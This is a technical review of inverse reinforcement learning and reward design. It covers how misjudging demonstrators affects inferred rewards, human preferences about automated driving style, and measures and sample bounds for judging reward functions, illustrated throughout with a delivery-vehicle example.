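An algorithm can misjudge how demonstrators behave and still infer a suitable reward. Skalse and Abate worked out when this is possible, assuming unlimited data. They count a departure from the behavioural model as harmless if the inferred reward is certain to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward or, under a weaker standard, to have the same optimal policies.

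| Assumed model | Harmless for the ranking of all policies | Harmless for the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong value of β | Any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong value of α | No simple description |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust to demonstrators' mistakes. If only four drivers in ten had missed the news about Mill Street, the best route would still have been the most common choice. The calculation would then give w ≈ −0.007, a small penalty per metre, and the vehicle would correctly take the short route. But nine in ten drivers were mistaken, which is too many for the model to tolerate.

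None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. This includes the Mill Street case, because a driver who thinks an open road is closed has the dynamics wrong. Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to a similar policy, but they asked only whether the policies were identical.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error using a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least about 0.5. They call such rewards nearly orthogonal, although by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°.

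Potential-based shaping explains how such a small error can matter so much. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing how well it fits the demonstrations. If the true factor is 0.98, the potentials no longer cancel, and an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′) remains at every step. The demonstrations don't limit Φ, so a state with a potential of 10,000 could add a spurious reward of 100 per step.

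Small changes in behaviour can cause even larger errors. If the observed policy is slightly off, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the two noisy ones, can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards. This is because a demonstrator who cares very little about the outcome acts almost at random, and would act almost the same way if they wanted the opposite.

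These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 10,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They recommend using IRL cautiously, examining the learned reward and combining demonstrations with other data.

### When a better model gives a better reward

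Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. In any environment with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues give an example with a single action between 0 and 1 and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, where a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The demonstrator's θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny range of actions next to 1. The range is so narrow that their policy as a whole hardly differs from the one the algorithm assumes. If the only recorded action is 1, the algorithm infers a θ close to 1, which is almost as far from the truth as possible. The example puts the demonstrator's bias exactly at the recorded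 action, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model if a condition called strong log-concavity holds. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many natural biases seem to meet the condition, but they found a nine-cell grid where it fails. In that grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

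In simulations by Hong and colleagues, demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, thought too little about the future, misjudged a spacecraft's engines or were still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the assumed model of the demonstrator became less accurate. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as the assumed model moved closer to how people really played.

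This is encouraging, but the accurate model was trained to imitate the same ten players, on tasks where the experimenters already knew the pad's position. The experiment shows that a better model would help without showing how to get one when the goal is unknown.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also point out that the distance between parameters can be misleading, since doubling a reward changes its parameters but not the best policy. The two sets of results are compatible because the Lunar Lander reward had one unknown number, while Skalse and Abate's theorems allow a separate reward for every transition. A short list of well-chosen features probably makes inference less sensitive to a wrong human model, but this again leaves much of the reward design to whoever chooses the features.

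### Informative mistakes

Mistakes can even help if the algorithm models them correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward was, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that reward. When it planned only three or five steps ahead, it merged if speed mattered little to it and left the road to overtake if speed mattered a lot.

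| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and found that seven were, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality. They suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, though this could be dangerous in tasks such as driving.

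The benefit disappears if the algorithm's model of the demonstrators is wrong. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In many cases, identifying the right kind of bias was enough, even without knowing its exact strength. This suggests that an algorithm for Mill Street might do reasonably well just by allowing for the possibility that drivers have outdated maps. Chan and colleagues could give the algorithm the correct model because all their demonstrators were simulated, but nobody has a correct model of real people.

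### Many imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only an upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, not a model of how mistakes arise. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator can only narrow this set, and if the limits are correct, the true reward stays in it.

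Their main experiment resembles the closed road. A 20 × 20 grid contains 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows about only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best score under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each demonstrator's loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
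| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it favours whatever demonstrators do most often, and for each shortcut, 19 of the 20 took the longer route. The new method benefited because the demonstrators together used every shortcut. If none of the drivers knew that Mill Street was open, the new method couldn't rule out that they preferred long routes, since a reward for long routes would make all of them look optimal.

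Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting reward ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. If a limit is too strict, it can exclude the true reward, and if it is too loose, the demonstrations rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting unknown limits by trial and error, much as engineers adjust the weights in a hand-engineered reward.

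### The designer's version of the problem

An engineer who writes "−1 per metre" doesn't need to know what drivers believe about Mill Street. Engineers instead err by mispredicting what policy a reward will produce. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the engineers knew what they wanted but didn't foresee that their reward would lead an agent to crash round in circles for a high score without finishing the course.

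These errors can also be systematic, as they were in the Hungry Thirsty study. Inverse reward design doesn't account for systematic errors because it assumes that designers are approximately Boltzmann-rational. Given the reward that made the agent stand at the water and drink forever, it would infer that the designer probably wanted something like that.

Engineers who write a reward by hand can at least train a policy on it and check whether it behaves as they predicted. A good fit to the demonstrations does not show that an inferred reward is right, because a reward that favors long routes fits the Mill Street recordings perfectly. The company can also watch the policy trained on the inferred reward, but the observer will notice the mistake only if they know that the road is open.

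## How agreement with human judgement is measured

Outside a simulation, nobody can look up the true reward, so any claim that one reward function is better than another eventually rests on human judgement. Researchers can check whether people and a reward function rank the same trips in the same order, test the function on cases with an obvious answer, measure how far it is from a reward function they already trust, or ask people to judge the policy's behaviour. The results depend partly on what the researchers count as judgement.

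### What people do, prefer and endorse

People's judgement might mean what they do, what they choose when shown alternatives, or what they would still endorse after learning the facts and thinking it over. Suppose a remote operator always steers the delivery vehicle round a patch of grass out of habit. After watching two recordings, the operator might prefer the one that crosses the grass, because the groceries arrive sooner. They might change their mind on hearing that the grass is a memorial garden. IRL usually learns only from what the operator did.

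*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared how people drive with how they like to be driven. Fifteen students first drove a simulator through 14 traffic situations, such as getting past a slow car or turning left at traffic lights. In a later session, they were passengers while the car handled some of the same situations in four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The participants didn't know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles that might have given it away.

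Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but most thought they were choosing their own. Depending on the situation, 80–93% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46–67% misidentified their own style. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they thought was theirs (0.86), but the style they thought was theirs correlated much less with how they had driven (0.40). One passenger, riding with a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

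An IRL algorithm that perfectly recovered the reward behind these students' driving would therefore have given many of them a car that drove too aggressively for their taste. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs other input besides demonstrations to learn how its passengers want it to drive.

The study had only 15 participants, though, and its simulator didn't move. Its significance test also counted each participant's choices in different situations as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The preference for caution wasn't universal either, since in one of the four test situations participants on average chose a style more aggressive than their own.

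Newer studies have mostly had similar results. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator with a full car cabin on a moving platform. They secretly recorded 32 people steering along a country road and later drove them along it in four styles. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 8.34 for a gentle style, 7.94 for strict lane-keeping, 6.96 for a replay of each participant's own steering and 5.73 for a sporty style. People may steer less smoothly in a simulator than on a road, which would lower the replays' ratings.

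Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, found a smaller gap when they asked 103 people about speed in written scenarios. On average, people wanted an automated car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves. People with the most trust in automated cars wanted almost exactly their own speed, so some of the demand for caution may fade as people get used to the technology. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers preferred an automated system that changed lanes quite differently from them, but they may have liked it because it also spared them from having to intervene.

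An engineer who knows about this gap can increase the weight on following distance, but has to guess by how much. An algorithm that learns only from recordings of people driving can't detect the gap. Scores for closeness to recorded driving, which most of the vehicle experiments relied on, can't reveal it either.

### Ranking the same trips

People find it hard to put a number on a trip but fairly easy to say which of two trips is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such choices to calculate a score for a reward function, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They illustrate it with a car that can arrive safely, crash, stay parked, or set off with a 10% risk of crashing:

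| Outcome | Total reward | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives with 90% probability, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The risky trip is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Four outcomes make six pairs, and the reward and the person agree on five of them. They disagree only about whether a risky trip is better than no trip. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total:

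τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The coefficient uses a version that allows for ties:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in agreement, Q the number in disagreement, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however much is at stake. Although the score here is 0.67, the one pair that the reward ranks wrongly is probably the most important. A policy trained on this reward would set off even if one trip in ten ended in a crash.

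For comparing inferred with hand-engineered rewards, the coefficient has an advantage over likelihood, which can give a hand-engineered reward a lower score just because its scale is arbitrary. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, so it doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either if the trips in each pair start from the same place. If they start from different places, shaping can reverse a ranking. This could unfairly lower the score of an inferred reward, which may contain unintended shaping.

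The result also depends on which trips people compare. If all of them are on the street, the coefficient does not measure how the reward treats a frozen canal. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores based on 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

They then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning looked at pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, taken or adapted from those that participants in the earlier study of that task had written. They had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories:

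| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better policies |
|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% |
| The functions, their coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

Given only the reward functions, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. However, the researchers generated the ranking from the task's true reward, not from a human expert's judgement, and used the same reward to decide which policies were better. The experiment therefore shows that, at least on a small grid, reward functions tend to train better policies when they rank trajectories as the true reward does. It doesn't show that a person's ranking, with its inconsistencies, would work as well.

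The Lunar Lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used a real person's choices, although that person was one of the paper's authors. Six participants saw the coefficient while tuning their reward weights, and five didn't. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average for those who saw it, compared with 20% for those who didn't (p = 0.042). With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious with the coefficient. Participants who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

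The same paper therefore trains rewards to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. For each pair of trips with total rewards G₁ and G₂, the smoothed score is

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred trip 1 and −1 if they preferred trip 2, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference. The score is close to 1 when the reward clearly agrees with the person and close to −1 when it clearly disagrees. On three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, rewards trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with the usual method for learning from preferences.

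The coefficient can be used to compare a hand-engineered reward fairly with an inferred one, because it requires only the totals that each gives to the same trips. But a reward will naturally do well on comparisons that an algorithm used to learn it, or that an engineer used to calculate the coefficient while tuning it, so a fair test needs new comparisons.

Even then, the reward function with the higher coefficient may not train the better policy. The reward learned for Tien and colleagues' reaching robot would have a coefficient of about 0.93 on new comparisons, but the policy trained on it usually failed.

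### Checking a reward against obvious answers

Knox and colleagues looked for flaws in published driving rewards without training any policies, using eight "sanity checks". Some apply to all 19 papers in their review and others only to papers with enough detail:

| Possible problem | What they found |
|---|---|
| Shaping that might change the goal | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
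| A crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward tolerates too high a risk of crashing | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Policies learn to exploit a loophole | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Something people care about is missing | No count |
| The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| Designers tuned the reward by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
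| The paper describes the task incompletely | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that something is wrong with the reward. The last four are only warnings.

One easy test is to compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never moves. Nearly everyone would choose the car that never moves, but under seven of the nine reward functions, the points for half a journey outweighed the crash.

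The check on risk adds a successful trip and asks how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose arriving earns 100, crashing −200 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of arriving, the reward is indifferent when

100p − 200(1 − p) = 0

so p = 2/3. The reward therefore favours driving until one trip in three ends in a crash. If each successful trip is 2 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash for every 5 km of driving. To accept no more than one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to change −200 to −999,900.

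Knox and colleagues compared these break-even points with the crash rates of American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards had its break-even point at a crash rate 2,000 times what they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. However, the researchers who wrote these rewards weren't about to put the cars on public roads, and one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

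A designer might have a good reason to keep the penalty low. With a large penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty separately and training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the policy gets better.

Their discussion of progress compares two delivery vehicles. One always abandons the groceries halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward of +1 per metre gives both the same average score, although customers would not consider them equally good.

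Knox and colleagues propose applying the same checks to learned rewards, since they see no way to evaluate such a reward fully without already knowing the true one. The calculations are the same for learned and hand-engineered rewards, so the comparison is fair in principle. But the results for a learned reward may be partly arbitrary. For example, demonstrators rarely crash, so the reward inferred for a crash is mostly extrapolation.

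An inferred reward may also contain an arbitrary constant. If every trip the algorithm considered lasted 200 steps, adding 1 to the reward at every step would fit the demonstrations equally well. But a successful trip would then earn 300 instead of 100, staying parked for 200 steps would earn 200, and a trip that crashed after 100 steps would earn −100. The break-even point would move from one crash in three trips to one in four. A designer who runs this check on an inferred reward should find out whether the demonstrations determine the answer.

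Passing the checks isn't strong evidence of a good reward, because they cover only the few situations that somebody thought of. For example, the reward that made agents drink forever in the Hungry Thirsty study would pass a check that an agent scores higher when it is neither hungry nor thirsty than when it is both.

### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, with no trips to rank and no policy to train. EPIC, a distance introduced in 2021, does this without counting harmless differences in scale and shaping. It first replaces each reward R with a standardised version:

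C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states drawn from the same distribution, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. If somebody has added potential-based shaping to R, every potential appears in this expression with both signs and cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

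distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance does depend on which transitions are used. Two rewards that disagree only about the canal can have a distance of 0 if none of the transitions are on the canal.

Skalse and Abate measured the effect of wrong behavioural models with a distance from a related family called STARC. This distance standardises both rewards, scales them to the same size and measures the gap between them. Unlike EPIC, it accounts for the environment's dynamics.

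A STARC distance of 0 therefore guarantees the same ranking of policies only under those dynamics. At the junction where left led to the goal, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for turning right rank all policies identically, so their STARC distance is 0. If left and right swap effects, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and the distance is 1. Using such a distance to predict transfer therefore requires calculating it under the new dynamics.

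In a simulation with a known true reward, researchers can use either distance to compare an inferred reward and a hand-engineered one on equal terms, by measuring how far each is from the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues point out that needing a true reward limits the use of these distances in reward design. The delivery company could calculate the distance between its engineers' reward and its inferred one, but a result of 0.4 would show only that the two rewards differ, not which is better. If the company treated the engineers' reward as the true one, that reward would get a perfect score by definition.

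### Judging what the policy does

People who can't read a reward function can still watch a robot and judge its behaviour, but choosing what to ask them is difficult. In an imitation test, judges try to tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. In other studies, they give ratings or choose between two recordings.

An imitation test suits robots that move among pedestrians, since part of their job is to fit in. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues inferred a model of how pedestrians move around one another, including whether they pass on the left or right and how their paths naturally vary. If the model is good, judges should find it hard to tell its paths from real ones.

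According to *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), a well-designed test of this kind gives strong evidence about whether behaviour looks human, but it is expensive because every new version of an agent needs new judgements. The paper proposes replacing the judges with trained models. This makes testing cheaper, but a policy trained against such a model could learn to exploit its errors, as it could with any learned reward.

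Human-like driving is also a questionable goal for a car. A perfect copy of the driving in the study by Basu and colleagues would pass an imitation test, even though many of the passengers wanted more cautious driving. An imitation test may also favour inferred rewards, which algorithms fit to human behaviour, over a hand-engineered reward that produces better but less familiar driving.

Ratings can measure preference more directly. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people each controlled a simulated pedestrian whose path crossed a robot's at a right angle, then rated the robot's social performance from 1 to 10. The paper's own method scored highest. The other two methods had similar median ratings, although one robot backed away before the pedestrian had moved and the other drove straight to its goal. A single rating therefore may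 not distinguish a robot that is too timid from one that is too pushy.

Separate questions help distinguish the qualities that evaluators are judging. The evaluators in *Drive My Way* (2026) gave a car separate scores out of 10 for following an instruction about driving style, for efficiency and comfort, and for perceived safety. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety, since a passenger may feel safe in a car that has failed to detect a cyclist.

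The self-driving company Waymo has collected ratings on a larger scale. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car. For some of these recordings, trained raters chose three possible paths for the next five seconds and scored them. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The raters could see what the other road users went on to do, which no driver could have known at the time, so their scores are a little closer to what people would endorse on reflection.

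A planner that follows a rated path closely gets that path's score, but the score falls quickly if the planner strays. At higher speeds, for example, a planner can be up to 1 m to the side of a path after three seconds without losing points, but at 1.2 m it gets only 6.3 for a path rated 10. The minimum score is 4.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with how closely each planner's path matched the one the car actually took. Across 19 planners, the two measures were only mildly correlated. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths, but raters scored it much lower than most. HMVLM was further from the recorded paths than many other planners but scored near the top. At least in unusual situations, similarity to recorded driving is a poor substitute for human ratings.

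Researchers still rank planners by this score, for instance in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The score is calculated the same way for every planner, whatever reward it was trained on, but it has some of the weaknesses of a hand-engineered reward. Under the basic rules, raters deduct 2 points for a collision, the same as for one needless brake plus one hesitation, although they can deduct more when a path has several faults. A planner whose path is far from all three rated paths gets 4, whether that path hits someone or is better than the rated ones. The candidate paths come from a model that predicts how vehicles will move, so they are less likely to include an unusual but sensible manoeuvre.

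The delivery company could run a fairer comparison itself. It could train one policy on the inferred reward and another on the hand-engineered reward, with the same algorithm and amount of practice. It could then film both on the same routes and show residents the recordings in pairs, in random order and without labels. Residents could judge only what the recordings show, however. If one trip in a thousand ended in a serious accident, 100 recordings would have a 90% chance of containing none, so the company would still have to count accidents over many more trips.

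Behaviour can also look right for the wrong reason. Judges watching Michaud and colleagues' agent go to its goal would have had no grounds to object, even though its learned reward function rewarded hiding the goal from view.

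## What demonstrations can and cannot establish

The delivery company's recordings show what its operators did on certain streets on certain days. With a few assumptions, the company can conclude from them that a trained vehicle will do about as well as the operators. They are much weaker evidence about whether the vehicle will avoid crashing or how much a crash would matter.

### Matching the demonstrator's performance

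The feature-matching method of Abbeel and Ng comes with a guarantee that has a short proof. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's discounted feature totals and μ(π) the learned policy's, and suppose the distance between these two vectors is at most ε. Each expected return is the weights times the feature totals, so the returns differ by

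|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second uses the limit on the weights, since a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Neither step requires the company to know the weights.

The guarantee relies mainly on the assumption that the true reward depends only on the chosen features. The limit on the weights only fixes the scale. If residents dislike noise and no feature measures it, a vehicle could match the operators on every feature while beeping for the whole trip to the customer. If the missing part of the reward is at most η in size at each step, the vehicle's and operators' returns can differ by up to a further 2η/(1 − γ), which is 200η when γ is 0.99. The guarantee also assumes that the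 vehicle and the operators face the same environment.

The company has to estimate the operators' feature totals from a limited number of trips. Abbeel and Ng proved that the following number m is enough for k features scaled between 0 and 1, with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With three features and γ = 0.99, about 2,900 trips are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a return within 10 points of the operators', where the highest possible return is 100. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

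Abbeel and Ng's proof guarantees the learned policy's performance only relative to the demonstrator's. In their driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five. In the car-hitting style, the demonstrator was colliding about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The guarantee applies equally to this policy and a careful one, so someone has to decide separately whether the demonstrator is worth copying.

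The guarantee doesn't cover the inferred weights either. In another driving style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The inferred weight on collisions was slightly positive, although the driver wasn't trying to hit anyone.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much tighter limits on regret by concentrating on rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations. Their method has three steps:

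1. Sample many reward functions from the distribution that Bayesian IRL produces.
2. Compute the policy's regret under each of them.
3. Sort the regrets and find the value that 95% of them fall below, moving up a few places because the sample is limited. With 1,000 samples, this means taking the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th.

The policy can come from anywhere, so the company could also evaluate one trained on its hand-engineered reward.

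Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain, and compared it with an older formula based on feature totals:

| Demonstrations | Limit on regret, Bayesian method | Limit on regret, older formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

No policy could lose more than 10 in these grids, so the older limits are useless. The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the limit that the Bayesian method produced from one. The Bayesian limit was correct in 98% of trials.

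These demonstrators were perfect, and the algorithm was given the right features. When demonstrators acted randomly 20% of the time and the algorithm assumed they were more reliable than they were, the true regret often exceeded the limit. The 95% figure therefore depends on the behavioural model and the prior, and a company with the wrong model can be confident in a limit that the true regret exceeds.

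A driving simulation shows why it helps to consider which rewards are plausible. The only demonstration lasted 100 steps and changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions. Brown and Niekum used it to judge three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Limit from feature totals | Bayesian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
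| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Comparing feature totals made the collision-seeking policy look better than the safe one, because its lane use was closer to the demonstrator's. The Bayesian method ranked all three policies correctly, because the demonstrator's choices at each step made it improbable that collisions were rewarded.

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) have the robot ask for demonstrations until this 95% limit falls below a threshold the user chooses. They divide regret by the gap in performance between the best policy and a random one, so 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. In small grids, five or six demonstrations usually brought the limit close to 0. Abbeel and Ng's formula would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a threshold of 0.1.

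The rule wrongly indicated that it had enough demonstrations in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught simulated robots with the rule's threshold set to 0.3. The rule stopped after they had demonstrated 22–25% of the states, compared with 45–69% for two simpler rules. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since it lets a policy lose nearly a third of the performance gap between the best policy and a random one.

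One of the simpler rules was to stop requesting demonstrations when the policy hadn't changed for several of them. Trinh and colleagues point out that this may only mean the demonstrations were alike. Their own rule has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. The robot can't request demonstrations about noise if noise isn't one of its features.

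*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed when the demonstrator is noisy and the algorithm chooses where each demonstration starts. The limit is extremely loose. It can exceed a trillion for a grid of 100 cells with four actions and γ = 0.9, whereas a variant of the paper's method needed only about 50 single-action demonstrations in an experiment on a grid of that size. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more informative result for deterministic environments where the model of the demonstrator's behaviour is correct. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the reward's parameters shrinks roughly as 1/n, and no method can do substantially better, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many demonstrations.

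### Showing that a reward is wrong

Demonstrations are often better at refuting a reward than at confirming one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how badly a proposed reward fits by the regret it assigns to the demonstrator. In their example, a person who could have eaten a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin:

| Proposed reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Demonstrator's regret |
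|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice is strong evidence against B but hardly any against A or C, even though A and C differ completely on cake and soup. If the muffins run out, the demonstration doesn't help a robot choose between cake and soup.

The same test works on a hand-engineered reward. Suppose operators regularly spend 40 seconds close behind a slow crowd when they could have dropped off the kerb and driven past. Under the delivery vehicle's three-line reward, they lose 200 points by waiting, at 5 a second, when driving past would have lost them 100. Unless the operators misjudged the situation, the weights are wrong, and an engineer can correct the weights without running an IRL algorithm.

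Passing the test is weak evidence because a reward of 0 everywhere always passes, and dividing any reward by 100 also divides the demonstrator's regret by 100. The company should therefore put the rewards on a common scale before testing them, as Trinh and colleagues do. Lazzati and colleagues also let the user specify a range for how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

Finding every reward compatible with the demonstrations can be much harder than testing one. Lazzati and colleagues proved that finding them all can require observing the demonstrator in every state, even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Still, Kim and colleagues showed that a finite number of imperfect demonstrators can rule out every reward under which the truly optimal policy would score very poorly. This works only if each such reward conflicts with some demonstrator's behaviour and the company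 knows almost exactly how far that demonstrator falls short of optimal.

If every choice has to be optimal, the recordings can rule out every interesting reward, as they did at the two patches of grass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a similar test for an agent that gathers noisy observations before making a decision. The test uses the agent's decisions in at least two environments with different penalties for mistakes. An optimal agent could have made those decisions only if a particular set of linear inequalities has a solution.

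### Three hundred trips without a crash

Suppose the operators complete 300 trips without crashing. If they crash with probability p on each trip, the probability of a crash-free record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.0099. The company can say with 95% confidence that the operators' crash rate is below about 1% if the trips are independent and typical and nobody deleted crashes from the log.

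This is not direct evidence about the trained vehicle, which does not drive exactly as the operators did and may take corners that none of them took. To reach the same conclusion about the vehicle, the company needs 300 crash-free trips of its own driving. Showing that it crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trips. A policy trained on a hand-engineered reward needs the same test.

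Feature matching can bound the vehicle's crash rate indirectly. If one feature records whether the trip ended in a crash, and the vehicle's average for that feature is within half a percentage point of the operators' true rate, the vehicle's crash rate is below about 1.5%. But the company would normally calculate that average in a simulator, so the bound depends on how realistically the simulator models crashes.

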